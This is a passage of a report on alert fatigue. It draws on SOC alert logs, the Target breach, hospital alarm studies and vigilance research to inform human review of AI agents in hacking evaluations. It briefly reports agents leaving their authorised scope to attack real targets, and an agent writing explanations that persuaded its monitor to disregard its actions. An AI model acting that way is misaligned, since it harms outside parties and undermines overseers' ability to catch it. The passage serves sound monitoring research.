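An earlier interview study seemed to contradict the complaints about false positives. In *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) spoke to 18 SOC members, who worried about the volume of alerts but did not consider false positives a major problem. Alahmadi and colleagues explain this by separating benign triggers from false alarms, their term for alerts where the detector is wrong. An analyst with a queue full of benign triggers can be overwhelmed and still think the detector works well.

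The interviews include examples of both. In one false alarm, a customer sold a product whose name contained the words "drop table", which is also a database command for deleting data, so every sale set off an alert for a database attack. In another case, analysts spent time on a flood of unusual network traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool. The detector was right that the traffic was unusual, but nobody had told the SOC about the tool.

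Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the 99% consisted mostly of benign triggers. The evidence for this is thin, because the person who gave the figure and the person who introduced the term "benign trigger" worked at different companies. Checking whether benign triggers are that common would require alert logs.

### Four years of alerts at one centre

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, obtained such logs from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, whose nine-member SOC protects a network with more than 17,000 users. They analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022, along with the SOC's reports on successful attacks. They also worked with two of the SOC's analysts to establish the causes of the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 onwards.

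| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attacks | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The 49% is a minimum, because the researchers counted only alerts with clear evidence of a harmless cause. However, it includes 2.6 million notices that the logging system had failed, which look nothing like an attack. The closest match for a sanctioned attack task is the 2.7 million alerts set off by outside security companies engaged to test the centre's defences. These made up 19% of all alerts. Most came from scans for a single software flaw, Log4j, in early 2022, so one authorised campaign can dominate a queue for weeks.

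The 1,114 alerts behind the 0.01% came from just three attacks, and the number of alerts an attack sets off is a poor guide to how serious it is. One attack, in which an intruder took over a database server and used it to scan other networks, set off 1,101 of them. Another, in which someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, set off a single alert on a day with almost 25,000.

An automatic system blocked the sources of about 45% of the alerts, which left 13,764 a day for people. If all nine members of the SOC had worked an eight-hour shift every day and done nothing else, each would have had about 19 seconds per alert, so they can't have investigated most alerts individually. These figures measure workload rather than fatigue, because Yang and colleagues did not test whether analysts read less carefully as the queue grew.

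The delays may have more to do with working hours. In the database attack, the intruder got in at 03:42 and the first alert came two minutes later, but an analyst recognised the attack and cut off the server only at 07:11. Across 20 years of incident reports, more attacks began outside working hours than during them, while discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 in the morning. The SOC operates around the clock but has fewer people on duty at night.

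Network alerts also failed to detect 4 of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. Account owners noticed two of these, and other people or tools found the rest. In all four, the intruder had taken over a legitimate user's account, and the centre's users often log in from abroad. A less tired analyst would not have caught these attacks, because there was no relevant alert to read. After one of them, which involved cryptocurrency mining, the SOC wrote a rule that later produced the single alert about the internal account.

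Eleven attacks at one research centre are too few to give a reliable miss rate for SOCs in general. The network is also unusually open to outside users, and the SOC had other sensors whose alerts the researchers could not obtain.

An analyst may make the right decision for the wrong reason. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a working SOC real alerts from their own queue and asked whether each one pointed to a true security problem. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* reports that 83% of the decisions were correct but that the employees rarely gave a correct justification. An organisation that reads its closed tickets to find out why staff dismissed an alert may therefore learn less than it expects.

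### The Target breach

The best-known case of an unheeded alert is the theft of customer data from Target, a US retailer, in late 2013. A US Senate Commerce Committee staff report, *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), reconstructs the events from press reports and expert analyses.

The thieves stole login details from a refrigeration contractor that had access to Target's network for billing. They entered the network on 12 November and tested malicious software on a few checkout terminals. By 30 November, they had infected most of Target's terminals, which then recorded the details of every card customers swiped.

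To get the data out, the thieves installed a second program on one of Target's servers on 30 November and updated it around midnight on 2 December. A detection system made by FireEye reportedly sent an urgent alert each time. Target's antivirus software had also detected malicious behaviour on the same server around 28 November. FireEye's system could have deleted the program automatically, but Target's security team had not allowed it to.

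According to the press account that Alahmadi and colleagues cite, Target's SOC in Bangalore picked up the alert and escalated it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The first FireEye alert came about two days before the stolen data began to leave the network on 2 December. The US Department of Justice told Target of the theft on 12 December, after the thieves had been copying data for ten days. They took about 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million people.

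The detectors worked and the warning reached people in time, so the failure came afterwards. It is much less clear whether those people had alert fatigue. The Senate staff say only that Target's employees could have taken the alert for a false positive "if the system was frequently alarming", and they give no figure for how often it alarmed. They also note that the alert had the generic name "malware.binary", from which an analyst could have learned very little about what the program did.

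Target's chief financial officer, John Mulligan, gave a somewhat different account at a hearing on the day the staff report came out. According to his testimony in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (2015), Target's systems logged more than a billion activities a day and narrowed them to a few hundred events for the SOC, where analysts opened dozens of cases a day. He said some of the intruders' activity had reached the SOC and that security staff had evaluated it.

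If so, someone looked at at least some of the warnings and made a judgment that Target was now questioning, much as OpenAI's responders did with the port sweep in June 2026. A few hundred events a day is also a far shorter queue than the one in Illinois. But Mulligan did not say whether the FireEye alerts were among the events that staff evaluated, and a company under investigation has a reason to say it evaluated warnings rather than admit it ignored them. The SOC's tickets from 30 November to 3 December would show whether staff evaluated the alerts, but neither Senate document includes them.

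### Shortening the queue

Most technical remedies reduce the number of alerts that reach a person by discarding some information or delaying some alerts, so they can lose or delay evidence of a real attack.

Grouping combines related alerts into one. At the Illinois centre, the monitoring software summarised each scan as a single alert, however many machines the attacker had tried. When Yang and colleagues used connection logs to reconstruct a separate alert for each target, 14.4 million alerts became 49.5 million, so grouping had cut the total by about 70%. However, only 52% of the grouped alerts still showed which machine the attacker had targeted. The connection logs contained the missing targets, but the centre deleted the logs after two years.

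That loss would be especially harmful in a sanctioned attack task. If an agent scans 200 addresses and one belongs to a real company, that address is the only evidence that the agent has left its scope, and a summary that records "200 addresses scanned" omits it.

Ranking leaves every alert in the queue but changes the order. Yang and colleagues gave each machine a daily score by adding up how rare its alerts' types were. All three of the successful attacks they could test stood out. This is encouraging, but they chose the measure after studying the attacks, and three cases are too few to show how often it would fail. NoDoze, a research system from 2019, ranked alerts higher the more unusual their provenance was, meaning the chain of programs, files and connections that led to each one.

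Any ranking by rarity will put attacks that use common methods low on the list. Among hacking exercises, Mythos 5's search for a phone number would probably have ranked high, and the more ordinary-looking break-in by Anthropic's internal research model would probably have ranked low.

Suppression removes alerts that match a known harmless cause, often by listing addresses whose activity the SOC has approved. Based on Yang and colleagues' figures, suppressing every benign trigger they identified would have cut the alerts that the Illinois SOC's automatic system left for people from 13,764 a day to an estimated 5,900. That reduction depends on hindsight and a great deal of manual work. Suppression can also hide real attacks, because an intruder who takes over an approved scanner can attack from an address that the SOC ignores.

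The automatic blocking system in Illinois was meant to act only on patterns that reliably indicated an attack. But it could not identify who had permission, and 39% of the alerts it handled were benign triggers, including scans by security companies.

Another approach is to write better rules, so that they produce fewer useless alerts. Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023) argue for this, as does *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), because filtering alerts afterwards doesn't fix the rules that produce them. But a more specific rule may miss a variation on the same attack. Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that vendors write loose rules on purpose, to keep up with malware that changes quickly, and that rules tied to particular internet addresses stop working when attackers switch addresses.

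### Letting a model sort the alerts

Machine learning can do any of these jobs, and many researchers have tried to use it for them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a 2026 survey, covers 87 core studies published since 2015 and groups the work into filtering, triage, linking related alerts, and using generative models to add context.

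Good test results may not carry over to a live alert queue. Yang and colleagues note that public test data usually contains a far larger share of attacks than the 0.01% they found, and tends to label all traffic as either benign or malicious. Data labelled this way doesn't test whether a model can distinguish a failed or authorised attack from a successful one, which is the hardest part of the job. Studies that use a real company's data avoid some of these problems, but outsiders often can't check the results. *Exploring the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Security Operations* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2025) criticises the field for relying too heavily on proprietary datasets.

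The models have improved so quickly that results from a year or two ago probably understate what they can do. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report led by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommend that AI companies with strong hacking models work with defenders to develop and test tools for sorting alerts. The most useful test would measure how many alerts about real attacks the tool closes by mistake, as well as how many hours it saves.

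People could cause some of those mistakes. In one common design, the tool groups similar sequences of alerts, an analyst labels each group, and the tool applies that label to similar sequences that arrive later. If the analyst is wrong, the tool repeats the error without further review. If OpenAI had used such a tool in June and labelled port sweeps from ExploitGym as harmless, analysts might never have seen the next one.

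### What carries over to agent tests

Benign triggers pose almost the same problem in monitoring AI agents as they do in a SOC. An evaluator whose agents are hacking practice targets is in the same position as a SOC that receives millions of alerts from authorised security testers.

Failed attacks matter more to an evaluator than to a SOC. A SOC can ignore most of them, because strangers scan every network on the internet all day and a scan that finds nothing does no damage. But when an agent tries and fails to attack a real company, the evaluator needs to know, because the attempt is out of scope and shows that the agent may try again. An evaluator who copied a SOC's filters could discard these warnings.

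SOCs also learn of attacks from the people affected, and evaluators may not. Two of the attacks that the Illinois alerts missed were discovered because the account owners noticed something wrong and knew whom to tell. A company that finds an unknown AI agent on its server has no easy way to learn whose test it came from.

The evaluator has a great advantage in knowing beforehand what is authorised, because a SOC often has to find out afterwards by asking around. In Illinois, the most persistent "attacker" in the logs, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking system and had not documented. The researchers also found 384 internal addresses that were scanning other machines for reasons nobody had recorded. Some belonged to legitimate scanners run by other departments, but the people reading the alerts did not know about them.

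An evaluator who records only which machines its agents run on will repeat part of this problem. Yang and colleagues recognised the authorised tests by the security companies' addresses, which is reasonable if those companies keep to their contracts. The same method would have classed the port sweep at OpenAI in June as benign. The record also has to list the targets each agent may attack.

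## Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospital researchers have tried to measure whether people respond more slowly as alerts pile up, which the Illinois logs could not show. They filmed nurses and timed their responses to alarms. They have also tested ways to cut the number of alarms, and some checked what happened to the patients.

### How a bedside monitor raises an alarm

A bedside monitor tracks a patient's heart rhythm through electrodes on the skin. It also tracks measurements such as blood pressure, breathing rate and blood oxygen. It raises an alarm when a measurement stays outside its set limits for a few seconds, or when its software detects an abnormal heart rhythm (an arrhythmia). It also raises technical alarms, for example when an electrode comes loose.

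Some alarms come from artefacts, which are signal disturbances unrelated to the patient's health. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, describe how toothbrushing can produce a signal that looks like a lethal arrhythmia. Other alarms come from default settings that don't suit the patient. At the hospital in the study, the heart-rate alarm went off above 130 beats a minute unless a nurse changed the limit. One patient with persistent atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) had an average heart rate of 130 to 135. Nobody adjusted the settings, and the monitor raised an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

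An alarm can be accurate and still need no response. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, call an alarm valid if it correctly describes the patient's condition, and actionable if the patient also needs treatment or a consultation with another clinician. The toothbrushing alarm was invalid. The alarms about the patient's fast heart rate were valid but repeated something staff could already see, so they resemble the benign triggers in a security operations centre.

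Bonafide and colleagues found that 76% of the intensive care alarms at their children's hospital were valid, but only 13% were actionable. On an ordinary ward there, 39% were valid and 1% were actionable. Perfect sensors would have removed about 61% of the ward's alarms but only 24% of those in intensive care, where most of the alarms that weren't actionable were still valid.

### A month in five intensive care units

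Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm for the 461 patients in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013, a total of 2,558,760. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of arrhythmia and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient with an unusually weak heart signal had set off 45% of these alarms, but even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were too.

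Many of the true alarms needed no treatment either. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that can stop the heart from pumping properly, and guidelines recommend treating it in hospital only if it causes symptoms and lasts at least 30 seconds. After excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself, Drew and colleagues counted 168 true alarms for this arrhythmia. Only 12 were for episodes that lasted that long, all of them life-threatening.

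The monitors often recorded enough information to avoid a false alarm. They tracked seven views of the heart's electrical signal, called leads, and in 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart, at least one lead showed a heartbeat. The monitors also had a mode for patients with pacemakers, but staff had switched it on for only a third of those patients. The others were more likely to set off false alarms, much as an undocumented scanner did at the Illinois centre.

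### Deaths linked to alarms

*Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), a warning from the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, counted 98 alarm-related events reported between January 2009 and June 2012. In these events, 80 patients died and 13 permanently lost some bodily function. In one case from 2010, alarms sounded as the heart rate of a 60-year-old man with a head injury rose and his oxygen levels fell. Staff responded only after an hour, when another alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing.

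Hospitals report most such events voluntarily, and the Joint Commission warns that its database contains only a small proportion of them, so the figures can't show how often alarms contribute to deaths or whether the problem is getting worse. The US Food and Drug Administration's database has a larger total of 566 alarm-related deaths between January 2005 and June 2010, but industry experts consider that an undercount too.

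It is also unclear how many of these deaths involved alarm fatigue, which the Joint Commission calls the most common contributing factor without giving a count. It does count some other factors in the 98 events: somebody had wrongly turned off the alarm in 36, the alarm system was missing or inadequate in 30, staff could not hear the alarm everywhere in 25, and the settings were wrong in 21. A single event could involve several of these. Alarm fatigue may lead a nurse to turn off an alarm that has sounded all day, but it doesn't explain a failure to respond to an alarm that is out of earshot.

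Drew and colleagues describe another death in 2010, which followed several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody on the unit recalled hearing them, and federal investigators took this as a sign of alarm fatigue. They may have been right, but staff also wouldn't recall alarms that were too quiet to hear.

### Do nurses slow down after many alarms?

In a 2015 study, Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours and measured how long the nurses took to check on a patient when an alarm sounded and no clinician was in the room. They compared these response times with the number of non-actionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

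| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Median response, intensive care | Median response, ward | Slowest quarter of responses, ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 9.8 minutes | over 17.8 minutes |
| 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 11.6 minutes | over 22.4 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 8.3 minutes | over 57.6 minutes |

In intensive care, the median response time was ten times as long after 80 or more useless alarms as after fewer than 30. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. Both patterns are consistent with alarm fatigue.

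The study was too small to adjust for other explanations, with only 27 alarms in the busiest intensive care category. Nurses with a heavy workload might respond slowly regardless of the alarms. Slow responses could also cause high alarm counts. If a sensor has slipped while the nurse is busy elsewhere, the monitor will keep raising alarms until the nurse arrives.

The same group's larger 2017 study could consider many factors together. It covered 100 children and 11,745 alarms, of which only 50 were actionable, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). This time, the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time. Nurses responded in 1.2 minutes to alarms for lethal arrhythmias and in 10.4 minutes to others. They were also faster if they had only one patient (3.5 minutes, versus 10.6 with more) or if the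 patient had already had an alarm that needed intervention (5.5 minutes, versus 10.7).

The researchers suggested that nurses use such cues to judge which alarms are urgent. *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, from Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, reports that nurses responded to actionable alarms in under a minute on average, but slowed slightly with each hour of a shift. According to HealthDay, the delays endangered none of the 100 patients. Based on this evidence, most of the slow responses seem to reflect good judgment.

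That is reassuring about typical alarms but is much weaker evidence about rare disasters. Even if nurses handled all 50 actionable alarms safely, they could still mishandle up to about 6% of such alarms in the long run, assuming the alarms were independent. Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that nursing researchers Azizeh Sowan and Charles Reed called the overall response times "astonishing" for a leading children's hospital.

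The 2017 result also doesn't rule out a slower form of fatigue. If years of useless alarms had made every experienced nurse on the unit less responsive, a comparison of two-hour periods would not show it. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded in 4.4 minutes, compared with 8.8 for the more experienced nurses. The newer nurses may not yet have grown used to the alarms, or may have been worse at recognising which ones could wait.

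*Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) describes an older study of adults after orthopaedic surgery. Nurses took about 58 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms and 42 to 45 seconds to respond to the rest, but the number of false alarms made no difference to response time. Patients who set off many alarms may have kept their nurses busier, so this study also leaves open whether alarm fatigue slowed the responses.

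### Workload or repetition?

There is much more data on medication alerts because the software records each decision. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software may warn of an allergy or a dangerous combination, and the doctor can accept or override the warning. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. Many overrides are correct because the doctor has information about the patient that the software lacks.

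Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for the overrides. One was overload, in which clinicians receive too much information to pick out what matters. The other was desensitisation, in which they respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it. The data came from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at outpatient clinics in and around New York and included almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts.

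Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient within a year. The number of patients or visits per year made no difference. This suggests that repetition matters more than workload, but visits per year is a crude measure of workload because a clinician may have more visits from working more days, without being more rushed on each one.

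Repeated reminders may also fail for a reason other than fatigue. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeat reminders for the same patient when they had overridden the first one, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. Someone who has considered and rejected a recommendation has little reason to reconsider it when the same message reappears. Removing the repeat saves time whether or not the clinician is fatigued.

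The evidence on desensitisation is weaker. Ancker and colleagues could follow only six new reminders over time, and acceptance peaked early and then fell for just one of them, a flu vaccination reminder. They thought this was probably because patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere. They also cite a study in which doctors' response rate to clinical trial recruitment alerts did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The drug alerts couldn't settle the question because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left the rate almost no room to fall.

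More recent work has relied heavily on self-reports from staff. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a July 2026 review, describes a UK study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a February 2026 interview study, clinicians said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's record for another purpose.

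One clinician in that study reported no fatigue from the hospital's alerts because the alerts were so poor that staff didn't rely on them. This would look like a good result in a survey, even though staff would probably not read an important alert. Asking reviewers whether they feel fatigued is therefore a poor substitute for checking what they miss.

### Fewer alarms and safer patients

Hospitals have reduced alarms in many ways, but few studies show that patients benefited. Paine and colleagues found eight studies of practical remedies published up to April 2015. Five measured patient safety, and only one of them reported an improvement. The table shows four of the eight, plus a study of individual alarm limits from *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a 2026 review.

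| Change | Alarms | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen alarm at 85% instead of 90% (randomised trial) | 61% fewer | Low oxygen for over a minute: 6%, against 2% |
| Heart and breathing limits adjusted by 15% | 43% fewer non-actionable alarms | No loss of safety reported |
| Disposable electrode wires (randomised trial) | 29% fewer signal-loss alarms | No adverse outcomes reported |
| Several changes together on a children's ward | From 180 to 40 per patient per day | No missed emergencies reported |
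| Oxygen monitoring for every patient on a ward, with wide limits and delays | 4 per patient per day; earlier rate unknown | Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges |

The first trial shows the danger of judging a change by the number of alarms. Lowering the oxygen limit removed most of them, but three times as many patients had low oxygen for more than a minute. Some of the removed alarms had evidently been prompting staff to act.

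A short delay removes alarms that would stop by themselves. Drew and colleagues calculated that waiting until ventricular tachycardia had lasted 10 seconds would have cut true alarms for it by 85%. They thought 30 seconds would be too long, because every episode that lasted that long was an emergency. The oxygen trial's researchers later estimated that a 15-second delay would have cut alarms about as much as the lower limit did, but would also have delayed warnings of sudden, severe drops in oxygen.

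An alarm that stops without being silenced may still have been useful. In *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, 67% of the lower-priority oxygen alarms ended this way. The alarm records could not show whether the babies recovered unaided or a nurse turned up the oxygen.

Setting limits for each patient avoids some of these problems because it removes alarms for readings that are normal for that patient. But it takes work, and Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018), in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, note that nurses may not adjust the limits because they are busy and already have alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues wanted monitors to detect a repeated alarm and suggest a new limit, so that nurses would not have to remember to change it.

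Another approach is to monitor fewer patients. Paine and colleagues mention projects that reduced heart monitoring in adults and oxygen monitoring in children with asthma or a lung infection, and the children's ward in the table disconnected patients promptly once they no longer needed a monitor. But in the only study with better patient outcomes, the hospital monitored everyone on the ward, with settings that produced very few alarms. Because the hospital added monitoring and restricted the alarms at the same time, the study can't show that having fewer alarms saved anyone. It does suggest that a hospital can monitor more patients without overwhelming its nurses.

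Discussing alarms at staff meetings has had limited effects. In *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms*, Bonafide, Localio and colleagues (2018) randomised eight units of a children's hospital, and on four of them staff discussed the patients with the most alarms at a short daily safety meeting (a huddle). Alarms fell for the patients they discussed, but not for the units as a whole, because the meetings covered only a few patients.

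Changing default alarm settings and training staff may not be enough either. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) tried both in one intensive care unit and reached that conclusion in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service*. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports a modest gain from giving nurses written guidance. Nurses responded effectively, by checking the cause and acting on it, to 39% of alarms before the guidance and 47% after. They still silenced, ignored or delayed responding to more than half.

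Newer research still measures alarms better than it measures harm. *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues, 2026) compared 62 intensive care nurses who received a reminder with 53 who did not, but the study was designed to improve nurses' performance and reduce their fatigue, not to measure patients' outcomes. Wearable sensors are also bringing alarms to patients who previously had no monitor. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review from March 2026, found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of these sensors' alerts, and in some studies staff had deliberately turned the alarms off.

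### From patients to agents

In the 2017 video study, 0.4% of alarms were actionable, about twice the precision of the example monitor on Anthropic's runs. Yet the nurses responded quickly to the alarms that mattered. People can evidently work with very low precision if they have other ways to tell which alerts are urgent. The nurses knew their patients, and an alarm for a lethal arrhythmia was more informative than one for a slightly fast heart rate. A reviewer with hundreds of identical port-sweep alerts in the queue has much less information for judging which ones are urgent.

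The hospital evidence also supports removing useless alerts at their source, as long as the change doesn't hide new information. Drew and colleagues proposed that monitors sound an alarm when atrial fibrillation starts or stops, but not repeatedly while it continues. An evaluator could similarly raise one alert when an agent first contacts an unfamiliar address and group later contacts with that address. Raising the threshold for all port sweeps would remove some alerts that matter, as lowering the oxygen limit would.

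Alarm delays work less well for monitoring AI agents than for monitoring patients. An abnormal heart rhythm that returns to normal after five seconds has usually done no harm, but an agent can publish a malicious package or delete an account in less time, and the damage remains after the agent has moved on. A delay is safer for an offline monitor, which can't prevent the action anyway, than for a blocking monitor.

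Unlike a patient's monitor, an agent's monitor may also read its subject's own explanation of events. Toothbrushing can look like a dangerous arrhythmia, but the patient doesn't write a commentary telling the monitor to disregard the signal. Mythos 5 did, and Anthropic's offline monitor mostly accepted it. A nurse who doubts an alarm can check another lead or look at the patient. The closest equivalent for an agent is to check records it did not write, such as network logs and records of who owns the machine it is attacking.

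## How well people review alerts when real harm is rare

It is hard to tell whether nurses on a ward respond slowly because of the alarms or because they are busy, but psychologists can vary one cause at a time in a laboratory. They have studied four causes that could affect a person reviewing alerts about AI agents: long periods of watching, rare targets, frequent false alarms, and too much trust in a machine that has already checked for problems.

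### Long watches

In the 1940s, the Royal Air Force asked for research into why radar operators missed signals. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial for two hours and report whenever its hand jumped two steps instead of one. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour, then more slowly. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the 75 years of research that followed, reports that a half-hour break, a telephone call, or feedback on their performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, but urging them to pay attention had no effect.

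Researchers still disagree about whether performance declines because people get worse at telling a signal from the background, become more reluctant to report one, or stop looking for a while. These explanations are hard to separate because people in such experiments raise very few false alarms, so growing reluctance can look like worse perception. In 2021, researchers using one method found evidence of all three, but when other researchers applied it to a large data set the next year, lapses in attention explained what had looked like worse perception.

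Mackworth's signal lasted only a moment, but an alert usually stays in a queue until somebody closes it. His result therefore applies best to a person watching a run live, which could take many hours, since the Anthropic runs that left their scope took 10 to 34 hours. Someone working through a queue can take a break without missing any alerts, though they will wait longer for review.

### Rare targets

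In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in *Nature* that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Participants searched images somewhat like airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Fleck and Mitroff argued in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that many of these misses happened because people had got so used to pressing the "absent" key that they pressed it before they could stop themselves. In their experiment, twenty people searched pictures of everyday objects for a tool, and half of them could press another key to correct their previous answer.

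| Share of pictures with a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

With corrections, rarity no longer had a statistically significant effect, though a modest effect could easily have gone undetected with only ten people per group. Participants also averaged less than three seconds per picture. A reviewer who closes alerts with one click every few seconds could make the same kind of slip, but one who reads a log for several minutes probably would not.

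Later research mostly supports another explanation, that people demand more evidence before reporting a rare target. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one but no worse at telling targets from other items. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Small studies tended to report the largest increases in reluctance, which may reflect publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller.

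It can be rational for reviewers to become more reluctant to flag runs when harm is rare. Suppose a reviewer distinguishes harmful runs from harmless ones with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and wants only to be right as often as possible. If half the runs are harmful, the best threshold misses 16% of the harmful ones. If 1% are harmful, the best threshold misses 90% of them. To keep the original threshold, the reviewer would have to treat a missed harmful run as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Judging reviewers by how often they are right, or by how many alerts they close, therefore encourages them to miss harm.

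Mind wandering may also contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of searches and concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed rare targets. If so, breaks may also help people find rare targets, but they are unlikely to be enough. Fleck and Mitroff's participants were offered a break every 200 pictures, and those who could not correct their answers still missed nearly a third of the rare tools.

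Few experiments use targets as rare as real harm is in agent tests. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes one exception, which used data from an airport security game. It reports that players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those appearing less than 0.15% of the time. In the earlier example based on Anthropic's runs, 0.2% of alerts were real. Reading a log is very different from playing a game, so these detection rates may not carry over, but they give little reason to assume that people will find nearly all the harm in a queue with so few real alerts.

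In the closest security experiment, *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), participants did simulated clerical work with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were most likely to succeed in the 1% group. Each person in that group saw only three attacks, so individual scores are crude, but accuracy across the three groups fell as attacks became rarer, much as it does in visual search. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox", because the more attacks an automatic filter removes, the more likely people are to miss those that remain.

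Unlike an email filter, which removes attacks, a second monitor that checks alerts about agents is meant to remove the harmless ones. In the earlier example, adding a second monitor raised the share of real alerts from 0.2% to 9%, so reviewers would see harm more often and might get better at recognising it. The paradox does apply when the agents themselves improve, because if newer models rarely leave their scope, reviewers may miss a larger share of the cases that remain.

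### Frequent false alarms

People may also respond less to an alarm that has often been wrong, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. Some aircraft collisions have been partly attributed to it. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) tested for this effect using 495 real-world alerts warning controllers that two aircraft might come too close. The share of false alerts was 45% overall and ranged from 28% to 58% across centres.

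Air traffic controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded late. An associated paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, found that aircraft came too close to each other no more often at those centres than at others. This is evidence against Axelsson's claim that most operators stop trusting an alarm by the time half its alerts are false.

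However, the controllers could also see the aircraft on radar, and they often changed a plane's course before the alert. They complied less with the alerts when a conflict was harder to visualise. A person reviewing an agent's log may be closer to that situation, because they can't see who owns a network address the way a controller can see where an aircraft is. The study's false-alert rates were also far below the 99.8% in the example based on Anthropic's runs, so the study can't show how people respond to an alarm that is almost always wrong.

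An unanswered alert is weak evidence of neglect. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, many of which were very brief.

Reducing false alarms too far can also do harm. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of cockpit warnings, found that people did better with a system that gave four false alarms for every miss, and concluded that systems prone to misses hurt performance. An evaluator should therefore accept some false alarms, though four per miss is a very different burden from hundreds per real alert.

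### Trusting a machine's check

A reviewer can also trust an automatic check too much. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), one of the researchers reviewed 90 records of agents' work with a detector's labels visible. For 67 of the records, the reviewer confirmed all the labels at once instead of answering each question separately. The labels may well have been right, but this agreement is weak evidence of that. The same problem arises when an evaluator estimates a monitor's precision from the decisions of people who have already seen its verdict.

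A clearer display doesn't necessarily make people more accurate at finding mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 people, for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, using an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, people worked with the agent to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong result. For the third, the researchers built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

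People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. The studies were small and involved everyday tasks, not attacks. The result is still worrying for people who review hacking runs, because an agent can follow a reasonable process to break into the wrong company.

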